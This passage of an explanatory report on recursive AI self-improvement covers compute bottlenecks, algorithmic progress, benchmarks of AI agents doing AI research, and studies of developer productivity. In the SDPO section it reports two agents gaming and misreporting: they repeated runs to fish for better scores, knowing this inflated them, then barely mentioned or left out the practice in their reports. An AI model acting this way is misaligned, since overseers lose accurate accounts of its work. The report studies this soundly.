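Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers learn little from an experiment unless it is close in size to the newest models. The relevant quantity is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

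The answers differ because a unit of compute got cheaper while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. The newest models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Compute also took a growing share of the companies' spending. If the relevant price is that of a unit of compute, the companies were moving toward the cheaper input, which suggests that the inputs are substitutes. If it is the price of an experiment, they were spending more on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

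The data are too weak to choose between these. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but another estimate for the same company and year has experiments using nine times as much as final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so that number can't respond to prices in the data, which nearly guarantees a σ near 0. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

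The higher estimate isn't secure either. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, but unlimited labor could still raise research effort about 270-fold if labor and compute had equal weights.

Eth and Davidson answered the worry about chips by arguing that better algorithms make experiments need less compute. This doesn't help if experiments have to keep up with the newest models, because the same algorithms increase the effective size of those models by as much. Their reply works only if something else changes too, such as AI getting better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that this ability has to keep improving. If researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but that number doesn't grow over time.

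In a 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill called for better evidence. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ, so that researchers would no longer have to guess it from old budgets and job advertisements. For instance, a laboratory could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute and compare how much they discover.

### Methods that work only at large scale

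Growing compute may also have produced some of the progress that people credit to better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models without the newer techniques and measured how much more computation the models needed to perform equally well.

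Together, the tested techniques saved a factor of only 7.9, much less than the 21.7 found by multiplying their separate savings. Including published estimates for several other improvements brought the total to about 76, which left most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained.

They found much of the rest by making the models larger. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it soon replaced an older design called the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a fairly poor standard and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage of even an early transformer grows to a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data, published in 2022, contributes a further factor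 of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360, and the transformer and the 2022 rule account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

These results fit poorly with Hanson's premise that useful improvements consist mostly of many small insights. Two large changes produced most of the improvement, and the handful of smaller ones that Gundlach and colleagues examined added little. But the results cover only the first stage of training, up to 2023. They leave out most improvements in data and the later training that teaches models to reason, where small insights may have mattered more. The extrapolation is also long, reaching budgets about a million times larger than the smallest ones measured.

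The results also give reason to doubt that software would improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps using one modern design and trains it with more computation every year. Although nobody has invented anything, the developer's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Some of the past growth in A may have been of this kind, and that growth would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

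Estimates of r come from the same years of rapid growth in compute, so they may be too high. Ho and Whitfill's middle estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. They calculate that with such returns and no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1, and Chan and colleagues accept that the growth in compute probably biases such estimates upward. They also give reasons why r might be higher than estimated. For example, most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, and a few brilliant AI researchers may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

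A technique whose benefits grow with scale can also look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory may need many chips to recognize a good idea. Chan and colleagues answer that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and they cite two papers, from 2020 and 2022, on how performance improves with size. But the 2022 paper corrected the 2020 paper, whose rule gave models too little data, partly because it was based on models that were too small. This correction is the factor of 3.7 in Gundlach and colleagues' total. Researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but in this case doing so led developers to waste a good deal of compute until somebody ran larger experiments.

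### Data and training time

A shortage of training data could also limit the feedback. Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Ho and others that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

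In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around the shortage. The model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. This method suits AI research fairly well because an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow, expensive laboratory test. The data shortage therefore seems more likely to make AI's other abilities lag behind than to stop AI from improving AI.

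Some data come only from real-world use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in *Asterisk* magazine, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. He and Cotra describe how the developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to let it fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. The limit applies mainly to products that deal with the public, so an AI that tests training methods in its owner's data center does not have to wait for people to use it.

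Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for some models. Chan and colleagues mention two ways to avoid waiting, though they don't know how far either can go. Developers can keep improving a model they have already trained, or they can use more efficient methods to reach the same level with less training. The second option uses up efficiency gains that could have gone into a better model. If efficiency triples each year, a laboratory that cuts a three-month run to one month uses up a whole year's gains. If research were ten times as fast, the laboratory would recover those gains in about five weeks. Long training runs would therefore limit how fast the loop could go, but the loop could still speed up a good deal before reaching that limit.

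### AI as "normal technology"

Narayanan and another computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, expect the main limits to lie outside the laboratory. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

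Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a process in which somebody invents a method, a company turns it into a product, people and firms start using it, and organizations and laws gradually change to suit it. Each step depends on the ones before, but inventors and companies also need to learn from what happens later. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about 20 years and still aren't finished. Early adoption figures fit this picture. In one set of slides, Narayanan noted that roughly 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but trying a tool is still different from reorganizing work around it.

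Narayanan and Kapoor meant their view to hold even if AI improves itself. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so people have many chances to shape the results however fast capabilities grow.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a research organization with Rishi Bommasani, who also studies AI and society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat the prospects of recursive self-improvement as an empirical question. They expect advanced AI to be transformative, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. They want institutions to reform, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defense.

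This claim is about the effects of AI, so one can accept it and still expect an intelligence explosion. A company can use its model for its own research before hospitals or courts adopt it. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is done on computers, its results are often easy to measure, and the companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Capabilities could then grow very quickly inside a few laboratories while most of the economy changed at its usual speed.

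Slow adoption also protects less against harm than it might seem to. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of the dangers forward. A business gains little until every link in the chain works, while an attacker needs to break only one. For example, a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank doesn't have to wait for the bank to reorganize.

Institutions can still slow the feedback itself by limiting its funding. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* observes that the laboratories justify their spending partly by the prospect of deploying their systems across the economy, where they face court cases, regulations, old computer systems and reluctant customers. If adoption takes longer than investors expect, the laboratories will have less to spend on chips. How much that would slow their research depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not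 determine.

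## Can AI systems do AI research on their own?

Most of these limits matter only once machines supply nearly all the research labor. Researchers test how close that is by giving AI agents a research task to complete on their own. An agent is a model that can write and run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next, often working for days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) sort such tests by who judges the outcome. In most of them a computer scores every attempt, while in a few, people read and grade the finished research.

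In RE-Bench, an early test with automatic scoring published in 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts the same seven engineering problems from AI research. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high.

### Programs that improve programs

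AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best versions found so far and gives them to Gemini, Google's language model, which proposes a change. AlphaEvolve then runs the changed program, keeps it if it scores well, and repeats the process.

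Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. It also reported that AlphaEvolve made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Gemini had therefore helped make Gemini cheaper to train, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. But the gain was small. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, developers gain 1% about every three days anyway. The faster routine also doesn't improve Gemini's next proposals unless Google uses the savings for more proposals or a better model. Yudkowsky's optimizing compiler had the same limitation.

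The Darwin Gödel Machine looks more like what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps the versions that score best on two sets of programming problems. But it rewrites only the tools and instructions around a language model, not the neural network. Kirgis and colleagues note that parts of the search procedure also stay fixed.

### Training a small model faster

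Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Experiments at this size take little computing time, and anyone can check a result.

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple loop for a similar task. An agent changes the training program, trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. These were improvements like better values for existing settings. Karpathy had missed them when he worked on the program himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

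Karpathy's result doesn't show whether a person could have made the same gains for less money. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for this, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on budgets below that level, and the person on budgets above it.

METR applied the measure to the speedrun. It calculated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates for the other entries. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, on improving the 78th record. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR repeated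 the measurements.

METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun, so the agents' contribution was modest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best agents, but called their work "mostly fiddling with knobs". The dollar figures are also very uncertain. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

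According to METR's figures, as the human contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the work needed for each further 1% reduction stayed about the same. In the Jones equation, that means β was close to zero, which is much more favorable to acceleration than most estimates for software. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. One contributor said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute, although that may not be true of the largest models, whose experiments cost far more.

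### Picking the low apples

The economist Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare this kind of research to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples faster and more cheaply than people do, but they can't reach the high ones, which people can climb to. An agent therefore does better than a person on a small budget and worse on a large one, as in RE-Bench. A second copy of the agent adds little, because the first has already picked nearly every apple within reach.

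In this model, a developer should spend money on agents first and then go back to spending it on people. Each new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier ones could not, which produces a burst of gains that soon runs out. Total progress may still look smooth, because developers release new models often and human discoveries put more improvements within the agents' reach.

If agents can only make discoveries up to a fixed level of difficulty, that limit is more severe than the duplicated effort that λ measures. In the Jones equation, adding researchers always produces more discoveries, even if λ is low. With a fixed limit, a million copies of an agent may discover hardly more than a few would. Recursive self-improvement can then continue on its own only if the discoveries within the agents' ability are enough to produce an agent that can make harder ones.

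A larger test from August 2026 gives the model some support. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. The agents had no internet access and started from a tuned but fairly basic program. These are the best results for some of the models:

| Program | Training steps needed | Share of the human improvement |
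|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,290 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since two runs of the same model typically ended their first day about 54 steps apart. But Opus 4.8 reduced the number of steps by 8%, whereas in METR's test it reduced the training time by only 1.5%. Steps and minutes aren't directly comparable, but METR started from a program that many people and a few agents had already tried to improve, so Cunningham and Shetty would expect a smaller gain there.

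The best run fits their model less well. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Its pace fell to about an eighth of what it had been, but it kept saving steps. When single changes no longer helped, it began to test pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helped together.

Prime Intellect found that almost all the models generated the same good ideas, but the best models ran better experiments. They repeated tests with unclear results and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, though people have produced some during the speedrun. In October 2024 a contributor invented Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's values, which cut the training time by 21%. Developers have since used it to train models thousands of times as large.

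These tests are good evidence that AI can do one part of the self-improvement loop, raising algorithmic efficiency, without human help when the models are small. They are weaker evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, because the agents improved a model far less capable than themselves and nobody used the improved training program to build a better agent.

### Can an agent invent a training method?

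Agents have also done well at some tasks closer to how developers make new models. In PostTrainBench, agents carry out the later stages of training small language models, normally within ten hours on a single chip. In August, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, reported that a system from the startup Intology had beaten the human baseline, though with huge amounts of compute. At Anthropic, agents working in parallel looked for ways to train a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one and outdid a limited human effort. Each training run took less than two hours, and a computer could score the result.

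*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of a harder test, designed by Epoch AI, in which agents had to match a recent human invention without having seen it. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on. They had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

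Sol achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO, while Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On a generous reading Sol achieved 35%, but part of that gain came from changes of a kind that wasn't permitted, and Sol's method made training much slower. The rest of the gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their working notes show that they recognized this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeated runs in its final report, and Sol left them out. A laboratory that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would offset some of the labor saved.

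SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data, so their task was mostly to implement a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 also started building the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text, so a lack of ideas was not the agents' only limitation.

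SDPO is a demanding standard because it was a successful project, and the comparison leaves out the many human projects that fail. The test also covers only one invention. But the speedrun tests combine an automatic score with a task where small adjustments are enough, and this test separates the two. The agents still had an automatic score, but they failed when small adjustments weren't enough.

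### Can an agent answer an open question?

Kirgis and colleagues removed the automatic score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

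They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

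The research went wrong early. Both agents began with sensible ideas, much like the original researchers', but within ten hours they had dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the paper about tables, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from inside the model. When these failed, it concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent.

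Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results. Perhaps agents cheat more when their task is to raise a number, but two papers are too few to tell.

Two papers are also too few to measure how often agents would fail, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, and saw nearly all the same failures. In a newer test with 25 research challenges, agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026).

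Many AI researchers had expected skill at programming to lead quickly to skill at research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 described roughly this progression. One thought a model that was really good at coding would almost already be very good at AI research. The agents in these tests were very good at coding, but their main weakness was poor judgment about which experiments would settle a question and when to start over.

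### How much of the work has a score?

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended and how much consists of raising a known score. If Hanson was right that progress comes mostly from small insights, agents that find small improvements in bulk could already do a large part of the work. But if most of the gain comes from a few large changes, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the years up to 2023, agents aren't yet doing the most important part. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI may become very good at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others, which would hold back the whole loop.

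The laboratories' own reports don't settle whether AI systems can do AI research on their own. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work with Claude. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026, and that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human help at least once. OpenAI also announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of Luna, a smaller model, and saved the company's researchers several weeks. But Luna is less capable than Sol, and an intelligence explosion requires successors that are more capable than their makers.

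The agents' limits may not last. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Developers might also find a way to score open-ended research. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research, much as they already use automatic checks in mathematics and programming. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reviewer can do that, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

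## How much does AI speed up its developers' work?

An agent that can't finish a research project alone may still save the people running it a lot of time. Uplift is the factor by which using AI raises a researcher's or engineer's output, so at an uplift of 2, one person with AI produces as much as two without it. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on what Anthropic's engineers said about their own uplift. Better evidence exists on uplift at particular dates, but the estimates range from below 1 to more than 10. They differ partly because AI has improved and partly because some researchers timed tasks while others counted lines of code, added up the hours agents ran, or asked people for their impressions.

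### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the most careful study, a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They worked on mature open-source projects, which they had known for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. For those tasks, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

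Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Drawing lots for each task matters because programmers who choose when to use AI may use it mainly on easy tasks, which would have gone quickly anyway. But the study had only 16 programmers, and the 95% range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from AI, and they had only moderate experience with AI tools. So the result is weak evidence about an AI laboratory in late 2026, where the models are far better and people use them all day.

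The difference between the speedup these programmers believed they got and the measured effect has held up better as a finding. They were off by about 40 percentage points on work they had just done. Better models don't obviously help people estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, and estimating may get harder once people rarely work without it.

### Why the trial was hard to repeat

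METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. The central figures correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, but both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

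METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The first trial had paid $150, so the lower rate may also explain some of the refusals. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

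Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it. If the programmer leaves out the last task, the trial shows no uplift. All ten tasks together take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, so AI makes the programmer 1.9 times as fast.

The tasks that did enter the trial hint at this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted large savings, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. The programmers could apparently tell which tasks AI would help with, though even the 25% gain is far below what people usually report.

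Timing tasks had also become harder. Some programmers would start an agent on one task and work on another while they waited, so nobody could say exactly how long each task had taken.

### Work that is fast but not worth much

The example of the ten tasks assumes that the 20-hour task was worth 20 hours of work. If the programmer would never have done it by hand, two hours of work with AI produced something of modest value rather than saving 18 hours.

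METR therefore distinguishes a gain in speed, which is how much less time the tasks people now do take, from a gain in value, which is how much more useful work people get done in total. When AI makes some kinds of work much faster, people do more of that work, including many tasks that weren't worth doing before. The gain in speed is then larger than the gain in value.

In an exploratory analysis, also from February, METR (2026) estimated time savings from the records of seven of its technical staff, who used the agent Claude Code in January. The estimated time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, and running several agents at once may have contributed to the higher ones. The analyst thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower and treated the factors only as a soft upper limit.

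METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about value in several ways, such as how many copies of themselves, working without AI, an employer would need to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2, at least a third lower than the median for speed.

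The survey's participants were self-selected. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email answered, and around 70% of the participants were paid. Seven people gave answers of ten or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

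Respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's trial found a slowdown during the period that the first figure describes. The two studies had different participants, so their results don't contradict each other, but the mismatch is another reason to treat the later figures as beliefs.

### Anthropic's figures

AI companies have published higher figures about their own staff. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic published the poll in April in the model's system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks.

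The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than reported, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate their gains.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. It also reported that the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

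Anthropic says that the fifth of its code not credited to Claude includes code that other programs generate automatically, and that it can't trace all of Claude's lines. If people had typed that whole fifth, they could have been writing more by hand than before they had any help, since a fifth of eight times the old total is 1.6 times that total. But one employee remarked that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. The share of code that AI writes is in any case a poor guide to speed, since a company could let AI write every line and then spend the time saved on checking it.

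Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Some of the extra work was also low priority. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as work that would not have happened otherwise. Counting them as four years of saved labor would overstate the time saved, as would counting the 20-hour task that the programmer would have skipped.

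Code review has become a bottleneck too, because Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can check it. The company also has Claude review every change, and calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. It still wants people to review code, perhaps because Claude would have missed the other two-thirds.

### Who makes the better research decisions?

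Faster coding matters less if people still have to decide which experiments to run. Anthropic tested the judgment of Claude models on 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model saw the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

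The rise in the models' win rate is more informative than its level, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A model could win often on these without having better judgment overall. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the researcher went wrong in one decision in ten, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would win about 24% of all decisions.

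A model like that can still help if it catches a researcher's mistakes, but the researcher has to recognize which suggestions to accept, because someone who follows all of them will do worse. Researchers who can already do this need less help. The judge was also a Claude model, so it might give higher scores to the kind of step that other Claude models suggest, although the low score on the second set shows that it didn't do so every time.

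Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how much room for improvement the original program has. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already done most of the possible tuning, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5%.

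### From eight times the code to faster research

Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold increase in code might mean for research. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, the result is:

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of work that is coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between code and thinking at 1, but Kwa found that other plausible values hardly change the result. If code is a poor replacement for thinking, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become at least 23 times as fast, which would leave them far more time to think. If code is a good replacement, they would now spend nearly all their time coding, and would need to code only about four times as fast to write that much. The uplift is between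 2.75 and 3.1 in both cases.

Uplift for researchers doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because a laboratory also needs chips for its experiments. Kwa used a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labor has a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. With those weights, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

The count of lines may itself be too high. In METR's first trial, the ten programmers who had tasks of both kinds wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the range ran from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is that much wordier, the true increase is closer to 4.4. Kwa also worries about code that works but adds little to research, such as an elaborate chart of how the parts of a project depend on one another. Nobody knows how much of this there is. The last column of the table supposes, purely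 for illustration, that it makes up half of what is left:

| Step | Lines as counted | Allowing for wordier code | Half the rest adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | 4.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Pace of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

An eightfold increase in code could therefore mean that research is only 20% faster. Kwa thinks the corrections are probably smaller than that. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by the spring, when AI was already writing most of it, so he doubts that wordier code explains most of the later rise. His central estimate for uplift is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate would be too low if AI helps with more than code, as the poll of Anthropic's staff suggests.

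The calculation helps explain an apparent conflict in Anthropic's figures. The system card that reported a fourfold uplift also described AI's effect on the overall pace of progress as "well short of" a lasting doubling, with gains mostly in engineering. With Greenblatt's weights, a fourfold uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast, which conflicts with that description unless labor matters less than he assumes or the staff overestimated the uplift. An uplift of 2.1, from the middle column, fits the description much better.

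Kwa calculates that a threefold increase in compute, which the laboratories get about once a year, makes research 1.6 times as fast. On these numbers, AI had sped up the work of Anthropic's researchers by the middle of 2026 roughly as much as one year's growth in compute does. That is a large speedup for a tool, and much larger than the 10% that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated for office computers.

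### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI published its first detailed account in September 2026, saying it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked.

By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human workday, including the hours of agents that other agents started. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures only total running time, so it doesn't mean that each human researcher had the equivalent of three more. Two agents that fail at the same task for a whole day count as two workdays. A better model that finishes a job in half the time would lower the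 figure.

Measures of how much text agents produce have the same weakness. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. No one at OpenAI has suggested that its researchers now make discoveries 50 times as fast. According to Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the company's use of agents has kept growing, recently doubling about once a month when valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

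Some of OpenAI's other evidence is closer to research. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had many more chips. Fewer of them asked colleagues for technical help on one of the main internal channels. One team stopped holding sessions for people with broken experiments because so few came. This suggests that agents have removed a source of delay, but it doesn't show how much faster the whole process became.

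OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how long tasks would have taken a person and whether the agents had succeeded. Success became more common between January and July. But people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so an hour of agent time may also require several minutes of a researcher's attention, which the count of agent-workdays leaves out.

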